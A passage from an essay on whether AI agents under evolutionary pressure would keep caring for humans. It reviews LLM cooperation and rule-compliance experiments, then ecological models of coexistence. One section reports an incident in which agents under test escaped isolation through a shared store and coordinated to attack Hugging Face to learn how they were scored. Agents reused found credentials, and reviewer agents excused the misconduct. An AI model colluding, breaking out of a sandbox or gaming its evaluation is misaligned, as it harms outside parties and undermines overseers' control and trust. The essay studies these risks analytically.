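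In the three runs where Claude agents learned to cooperate, first-generation donations averaged 50 to 54 per cent of the donor's resources, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two runs where they did not. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation may need to start above a threshold, similar to the early majority required in the models of enforcement, but five runs are too few to establish one.

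Some of the rise in cooperation may not be due to selection. In the most successful Claude run, new agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, these differences belong to the term for change between parent and offspring. The way a model rewrites advice could therefore raise or lower cooperation even if every agent were equally likely to survive.

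Willis and colleagues used newer models, let them compete with one another, enlarged the groups, and removed reputations, so their worse results don't show that newer models are less cooperative. Reputation probably matters, because cooperation among Claude agents rose less when Vallinder and Hughes let donors see only one round back.

Evidence on punishment and exclusion is still limited. Willis and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Piedrahita and colleagues that gave agents a way to punish. According to its title, reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. In Chassang's farming simulation, agents could refuse to trade with one another, which slowed the loss of sharing but did not prevent it.

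### When a small penalty weakens a rule

Penalties can also change how an agent treats a rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve language models act as a company's purchasing assistant. An environmental regulation required the company to use certified suppliers. The cheapest of these charged $5,200, while an uncertified supplier charged $2,800. This tests something closer to concern for humans than a donor game does, because environmental rules protect people outside the purchase.

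When the prompt stated the rule as a command and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models always obeyed it. The researchers then added that an audit was unlikely and that the fine was $2,400, exactly what breaking the rule would save. Compliance fell in seven models, including drops from 100 to 34 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash and to 48 per cent in Gemma 4. Five models still always complied. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents picked up their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

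In the models of enforcement, a penalty that is too small merely fails to deter. In this experiment, it led some agents to treat a prohibited action as allowed if they accepted the penalty. Weak enforcement of a norm about humans by AI agents might therefore weaken a disposition that training had instilled. However, the assistants had instructions to keep costs down, and the experiment did not include selection or inheritance.

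### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large population of agents had an unplanned opportunity to harm outsiders. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that involve breaking into software. Many of the tasks were impossible to complete in the required way. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but some discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared software store.

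METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents then sent more than 70,000 messages and files over about five days. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored so that they could cheat. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on one internal research model, and nearly all the others on GPT-5.6 Sol.

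METR found that among 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, participation rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent after one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. Agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research and because they were inclined to help their "peers".

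A few agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical", according to OpenAI's report, and another judged a fellow agent's uploads malicious and took no part. Even if these refusals deterred some other agents, participation still became nearly universal. The attack wound down after a large fraction of the agents stopped running at the same time, probably because an outside process ended them. Hugging Face then cut off the rest.

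Refusing to work with an attacker on the message board had little effect because it withheld only one agent's work. The attacker could still read everyone's findings and work with hundreds of others. In the farming game, by contrast, a farm that nobody trades with makes no beer.

The agents could restrain one another by posting "HOLD" and "VETO" messages, which they often obeyed. One agent announced a countdown and waited for objections before replacing a shared file, though another gave its peers only about 40 seconds to object. These practices protected the group's projects, not outsiders. One agent that had obtained credentials for a cloud service noted that the board did not prohibit using them elsewhere, and concluded that it was free to see what the credentials could access.

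### Whether agents favour other AIs

Agents also made sacrifices for one another. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the group useful information. Others acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little budget left.

The investigation itself shows hints of partiality. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents that METR used to analyse the transcripts often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. In one case, a reviewer did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. A second reviewer then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the action.

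But neither observation compares how agents treat AIs with how they treat humans. The agents might have made the same sacrifices for human teammates, and a reviewer might adopt a human hacker's viewpoint just as readily. An OpenAI researcher also noted that training had taught the agents to collaborate with other agents in certain cases. A proper test would give agents the same request, or the same misconduct to judge, and vary only whether it came from a human or an AI.

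### Spreading ideas or reinventing them

Chassang interprets the incident as the evolution of ideas rather than of agents. He compares the ideas to plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another, sometimes across species. Plasmids help spread antibiotic resistance. An idea could likewise spread between agents that share no lineage.

METR's evidence partly supports this. After one agent introduced signed messages to prevent impersonation, others adopted the method, including a later wave of agents that found the board. But agents also had the same ideas independently. Two apparently invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart. And after OpenAI erased an earlier message board on 6 July, agents had built new ones by the end of 8 July.

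When nearly all agents run on one model, an idea can reappear without any agent passing it on, because other copies can think of it again. Deleting a harmful idea may therefore achieve little. Concern for humans might reappear in the same way. If a model's training inclined it to spare people, its copies might return to doing so after a persuasive argument had led them to stop.

Chassang suggests training agents to recognise misconduct by other agents, preserve the evidence and report it to humans or other agents. In this incident, reporting to humans could have been more effective than refusing, because people could cut off the attackers' access. Reporting to humans would be less useful once they had lost that power.

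### What a closer experiment would need

Cooperation among agents can conflict with concern for humans, as the message board shows. Vallinder and Hughes ask how agents could evolve cooperation that benefits society and still refuse to collude against human interests. Of the selection experiments here, only Chassang's gives humans a share of the output, and each of his runs used a single model.

Short experiments could also miss a slow decline. In the baseline with c at 0.1, preservers that start as 99 per cent of a population still make up 97 per cent after ten generations. In a population of only 12, a much smaller disadvantage would also be hard to distinguish from chance. Willis and colleagues ran far more generations, but their users could only choose among strategies written at the start, so no new kind of preserver or non-preserver could appear. *Social physics in the age of artificial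 intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) lists the link between short behavioural experiments and long-term evolution in mixed populations of humans and AI as an open question.

Adapting Willis and colleagues' design could test the question more directly. The public pool would go to people outside the game, agents could refuse to play with those that gave nothing, and the models would keep writing new strategies as the population changed. Running the same experiment without the option to refuse would show whether exclusion kept the givers from disappearing.

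## How weaker species persist alongside stronger ones

Selection experiments with AI agents have run for a few thousand generations at most. Living species have competed for far longer, and many weak ones still live alongside much stronger ones that show no concern for them. Humans might likewise survive among AI agents that ignored them, even if no preservers were left. That depends on what has kept weaker species alive so far.

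### When competitors can coexist

According to the competitive exclusion principle, two species that need exactly the same limited resources can't coexist indefinitely, because the one that uses them slightly better eventually displaces the other. Georgy Gause's experiments in the 1930s popularised the idea (Clark, Shoemaker and colleagues, 2025, *A practical guide to characterising ecological coexistence*). Later work showed that, in a large class of models, the number of species that coexist stably can't exceed the number of factors that limit their growth. These factors include resources such as light or nitrogen, but also predators and differences between places or seasons.

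The standard model of competition takes its name from Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra. In this model, species 1 grows at the rate

r₁n₁ × [1 − (n₁ + e₁₂n₂)/K₁]

Here n₁ and n₂ are the two species' numbers, r₁ is species 1's growth rate when uncrowded, and K₁ is the number the environment could support if species 1 had it to itself. The overlap e₁₂ compares the two species: one member of species 2 crowds species 1 as much as e₁₂ of its own members would. Swapping the subscripts gives the equation for species 2. The species coexist stably if

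1/K₁ > e₂₁/K₂ and 1/K₂ > e₁₂/K₁

Each left side measures how much one more individual slows its own species' growth, and each right side measures how much that individual slows the other species' growth. So each species has to limit its own growth more than it limits the other's.

Suppose the environment could support 400 members of a weaker species if no stronger species were present. Each member of the stronger species takes up as much room as 0.3 members of the weaker one, and each member of the weaker species takes up as much room as 0.5 members of the stronger one. The outcome depends on how many members of the stronger species the environment could support.

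| Capacity for the stronger species | Stronger species' numbers | Weaker species' numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 353 | 294 |
| 1,000 | 941 | 118 |
| 1,200 | 1,176 | 47 |
| 1,400 | 1,400 | 0 |

The weaker species disappears once the stronger one's capacity reaches about 1,333, even though no individual has become more harmful. If the stronger species keeps finding ways to expand, any overlap between the two will eventually eliminate the weaker one.

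*Mechanisms of maintenance of species diversity* (Chesson, 2000) measures stable coexistence by how fast each species recovers from low density. In the example, a few members of the weaker species arriving among 1,000 of the stronger would multiply because there would be room for 100 of them, but among 1,400 there would be no room. *Permanence via invasion graphs* explains that two competitors coexist if each can grow when it is rare and the other is established. In larger communities, Clark and colleagues call the ability to grow when rare necessary but not sufficient for coexistence. Some species also need a minimum number to grow at all. A small group of humans could be in that position if it relied on medicines and machines that only a large society can make.

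Chesson also distinguishes two kinds of mechanisms that help competitors coexist. Equalizing mechanisms reduce the difference in their average fitness, while stabilizing mechanisms make each species limit itself more than it limits others. Only stabilizing mechanisms can keep competitors together indefinitely. If we treat preservers and non-preservers as the competitors, a low c is equalizing, because it slows the preservers' decline but gives them no advantage when they are rare. Recursive enforcement is destabilizing, because enforcers do worst when they are rare.

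If humans rewarded preservers from a fixed budget, both types of agent would persist. Suppose people identify preservers perfectly and divide among them a sum equal to 2 per cent of what all agents together normally earn. The fewer preservers there are, the more each one gets. If each preserver gives up 10 per cent of normal earnings (c = 0.1), the reward exactly covers that loss when preservers are 20 per cent of the population. Their share grows when it is below 20 per cent and shrinks when it is above.

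### Different resources and refuges

Bacteria and archaea, single-celled organisms without a nucleus, persist beside complex life mostly because they can live where it can't. *The biomass distribution on Earth* (Bar-On, Phillips and Milo, 2018) estimates that bacteria contain about 70 billion tonnes of carbon and archaea about 7 billion, compared with 2 billion for all animals. About 90 per cent of the bacterial carbon is deep underground, mostly in aquifers and below the seafloor, where cells may take months to thousands of years to replace themselves. These numbers are uncertain. *Distribution of biomass on the planet*, in the Encyclopedia of the Environment, describes a reassessment that puts the two groups together at only 23 to 31 billion tonnes, still more than ten times the figure for animals.

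Microbes in deep rock live on resources that no large animal wants, so they are safe without needing to be spared. Humans cannot retreat to a niche like this because they need food that grows in sunlight, fresh water and a narrow range of temperatures.

A refuge can protect a species even if it wants the same things as its competitors or predators. The tuatara, a lizard-like reptile of New Zealand, is the last survivor of an order that was widespread in the age of the dinosaurs. It disappeared from the mainland after people arrived with rats, which eat its eggs and young, but survived on small offshore islands. People have since cleared rats from more islands and returned some tuatara to fenced reserves on the mainland. The islands once protected the tuatara without any human effort, but rats can reach them, so people now have to protect it by keeping the rats out.

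For humans, a refuge from AI agents would have to be a place the agents couldn't reach or had no use for. Earth is a poor candidate, at least at first, because the agents' factories and power stations are here.

### Usefulness and integration

Domesticated animals show how well a species can do by being useful. In the 1850s, wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals together, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025). Humans and domesticated mammals now weigh about 1.1 billion tonnes. Wild mammals have since fallen to about 60 million, according to the Weizmann Institute, where the study's lead author works. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) puts cattle alone at 38 per cent of mammal biomass and all wild mammals at 5 per cent.

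Cattle have thrived, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, is extinct. It competed with cattle for pasture, and people hunted it. The last one died in Poland in 1627.

A species that people keep because it is useful can also decline when they no longer need it. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915, when farms and cities relied on them, and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull as well as before, but tractors and trucks had replaced them. Humans would be in a similar position with AI lineages that help them only until the AIs can repair themselves.

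Being useful to a stronger species does not guarantee a weaker one good living conditions. Farmers who breed chickens for meat usually kill them at about six weeks old. A species can therefore multiply enormously while its members live short, unpleasant lives. The size of the human population would be a poor measure of whether AI agents were looking after people.

In the closest association, one species becomes part of another. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that release energy from food, descend from bacteria that began living inside another cell well over a billion years ago. They can't leave, and in humans they pass only from mother to child, so a mitochondrion generally does well only if its host does. This made their survival very secure, but they lost their independence. Human mitochondria keep genes for only 13 proteins, and the cell's nucleus holds the genes for the more than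 1,000 others they use. If humans survived by becoming components of a larger system, that system might preserve only the human functions it needed.

### Partners that punish cheats

Many species depend on partners that could take the benefits and give nothing back, which biologists call cheating. Soybeans get nitrogen from rhizobia, bacteria that live in nodules, small swellings on the plants' roots. Rhizobia convert nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, which takes energy they could use to reproduce. Because several lineages usually share a plant, a lineage that stopped supplying nitrogen could live off the others' work. Preservers face the same problem among agents that ignore humans.

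In 2003, Toby Kiers, Robert Rousseau, Stuart West and Ford Denison tested whether soybeans penalise rhizobia that supply no nitrogen. They replaced the air around some of the roots with argon and oxygen, leaving only traces of nitrogen. They estimated that rhizobia there could supply only about 1 per cent of the usual amount. This let them compare bacteria of the same strain, so the cheats and the helpers differed only in how much nitrogen they supplied. They ran the experiment on whole plants, on half of a plant's roots and on single nodules.

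Preventing the rhizobia from supplying nitrogen cut their reproductive success by about half. Within 48 hours, the affected nodules let in less oxygen, which is probably how the plants penalised the bacteria. A nitrogen shortage is unlikely to explain the result, because the researchers estimated that even 1 per cent of the normal supply would have let the bacteria quadruple during the ten days of the single-nodule experiments.

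The test may overstate how badly natural cheats do. In argon, the enzyme that captures nitrogen still uses energy to make hydrogen, so a strain without a working enzyme would save more energy. *Experimental and modelling approach to the legume-Rhizobium interaction* used such a strain alongside a normal one and found no evidence that soybeans penalised it. Cheats also persist in nature. *Explaining the persistence of less-mutualistic rhizobia despite legume host sanctions* reports that nodules with more than one strain are common in wild lupines, so a cheat might escape penalties by sharing a nodule with bacteria that capture nitrogen.

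Plants don't face the free-rider problem that makes punishment fragile among AI agents. In *Sanctions and mutualism stability*, West, Kiers and colleagues modeled plants that benefit from imposing sanctions because they keep resources that would have gone to useless nodules. Each plant gains even if no other plant imposes sanctions.

Cleaner fish eat parasites off larger fish, called clients, but they prefer the clients' mucus, which the clients need. Clients that can visit several cleaners swim away from one that bites, while clients with only one cleaner nearby chase it. In *Punishment and partner switching cause cooperative behaviour in a cleaning mutualism*, Bshary and Grutter (2005) tested both responses with 24 cleaners and plastic plates that held two kinds of food. The cleaners strongly preferred prawn to a mixture containing fish flakes. Whenever a cleaner ate prawn, the plate moved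 away from it in one group of eight and chased it in another group of eight.

After six training sessions, both groups ate significantly less prawn than before, even from a plate that no longer responded. Eight untrained cleaners ate only prawn until it was gone. The experiment shows that individual cleaners learn from penalties, whereas the soybeans changed how many descendants the bacteria left.

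*The interplay between satiation and temptation drives cleaner fish Labroides dimidiatus foraging* found that well-fed cleaners were more cooperative than hungry ones, but that they cheated in tests with plates when the temptation was high. A client's threat to leave is weaker if it needs the service badly. *Levels of cooperation increase during interactions with iterated decision-making* notes that clients with more parasites have more to gain from staying.

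In both partnerships, the one that receives the service can withhold something its partner needs. The soybean controls the rhizobia's oxygen, and the client controls access to its body. Humans have the same power over AI agents while they control electricity, repairs and money. If AI agents took over those resources, humans would be in the position of the rhizobia and would have to keep supplying something useful to the agents.

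Humans would also be better at penalising AI agents if they could manage without AI. Kiers (2006) found that soybeans penalised rhizobia more severely when the plants had nitrogen from another source. A society that had forgotten how to run its farms without AI agents could hardly cut off an agent that behaved badly.

### Species that did not survive

Neanderthals disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans spreading across Europe. They needed much the same food and shelter as modern humans, so they had no separate niche to retreat to. Researchers still disagree about how much competition, climate, disease and small numbers each contributed. The two groups also interbred, and roughly 2 per cent of the DNA of people with ancestry outside Africa comes from Neanderthals, though this genetic survival did not help the Neanderthals alive at the time.

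Large mammals suffered similar losses on most continents. According to Bar-On and colleagues, humans contributed to the extinction of around half of the land mammal species weighing more than 40 kilograms between about 50,000 and 3,000 years ago. *Global late Quaternary megafauna extinctions linked to humans, not climate change* (Sandom, Faurby and colleagues, 2014) compared the two explanations country by country and found that humans explained the extinctions better. A genetic study of 139 surviving species, *Worldwide Late Pleistocene and Early Holocene population declines in extant megafauna*, found that 91 per cent had declined and estimated that large animals' total biomass fell by 92 to 95 per cent over 50,000 years. Estimates of what lived before humans arrived are rough, however, and people who quote them often ignore this, according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could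 lead to misoriented sustainability policies*.

Hunters could wipe out these species without wanting to, because large animals breed so slowly that a modest harvest is enough. If a population could grow by 3 per cent each year and hunters then killed 5 per cent of it, its numbers would halve about every 32 years.

Extinctions of large animals were less severe in Africa and southern Asia, where people and their ancestors had long lived alongside them. They were worst where *Homo sapiens* was the first human species to arrive, according to *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions*. This partly supports Assadi's view that introducing AI gradually would be safer than a sudden confrontation. But African animals had hundreds of thousands of years to adapt to humans, while people might have a few decades to adapt to AI.

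Great apes other than humans have survived, but every species is endangered or critically endangered. Fewer than 800 Tapanuli orangutans remain, all in one area of Sumatra, compared with more than 8 billion people. Like humans facing advanced AI, these apes are intelligent animals whose habitat a more capable species can use for other purposes, and their intelligence has given them little bargaining power.

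### Whether conservation is restraint

Mountain gorillas are perhaps the clearest precedent for a dominant species preserving a weaker one. The population in the Virunga mountains fell to about 250 in 1981 and had recovered to 604 by 2016, after years of work by rangers and vets. Counts published by 2019 put the total at 1,063, including a second population in Uganda. People leave the gorillas' forest standing, protect them from poachers and give them medical care.

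But the gorillas also bring in money. In 2017, Rwanda raised the price of a permit to visit them to $1,500. Conservation can cover its costs through tourism, clean water or fish stocks, and it is then closer to farming than to sacrifice under the rule that Hare and colleagues propose for help between species. Some conservation is still restraint, because people also protect species that hardly anyone will ever see.

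Conserving other species has cost people little so far. In 2022, governments agreed to conserve 30 per cent of the world's land and sea by 2030 and to raise at least $200 billion a year for biodiversity, about 0.2 per cent of that year's world output. They have not yet shown that they will do either. The $200 billion leaves out what people could have earned from the protected land, although countries have tended to protect high, dry and remote areas that few people wanted to farm.

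Restraint is much easier when people have to give up little, as the history of whaling shows. The International Whaling Commission voted in 1982 to suspend commercial whaling, long after petroleum had replaced whale oil in lamps and hunters had made many species scarce. Wild marine mammals have since recovered a little, but their total weight is still about 70 per cent lower than in the 1850s, according to *The global biomass of mammals since 1850*. Japan left the commission in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

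Conservation is also too recent for anyone to know whether such restraint can withstand selection. The United States created Yellowstone, often called the first national park, in 1872, about six human generations ago. In the baseline with c at 0.2 per cent, preservers that started as 99 per cent of a population would still make up 98.99 per cent after six generations. Conservation has spread among people through argument, law and affection for animals, and nobody has had time to see whether societies that neglect nature outcompete the rest.

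### What humans and AI agents would compete for

These precedents give little reason to hope that a dominant species will hold back. Most weaker species that persist do so because the stronger one can't reach them, doesn't want what they use, or gains something from them. Humans differ from all of these species because they are making their potential competitor, which gives them some influence over what it wants. Mammoths had no such influence over people. Humans can also own property, negotiate and explain what they need, and if agents respect any of this, the comparison with mammoths becomes much weaker.

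If AI agents don't act to preserve humans, the outcome depends on how much the needs of the two overlap. Both need land, and farms and pasture already occupy nearly half of the world's habitable area. Suppose Earth could support 10 billion people without AI, and each agent used a thousandth of the room that one person needs. Under the Lotka–Volterra model, 10 trillion agents would then leave no room for people.

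AI agents could increase the world's output many times over and still leave humans with less than they have now. Something similar happened to wild mammals. Our World in Data explains that humans roughly quadrupled the total weight of mammals after 1850 by adding fossil fuels, fertiliser and better crops, but nearly all of the gain went to people and their livestock, while wild mammals declined.

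Climate might become a problem before lack of space does, because machines can work at temperatures that would kill people or crops. Nearly all the energy a computer uses ends up as heat. By a rough calculation, if agents used 1,200 terawatts of nuclear power on Earth, the heat would equal about 1 per cent of the sunlight the planet absorbs. That is nearly as much extra heating as human activity causes today, mainly through greenhouse gases. It is also about 60 times humanity's present energy use, a level agents would reach after about six doublings from present use.
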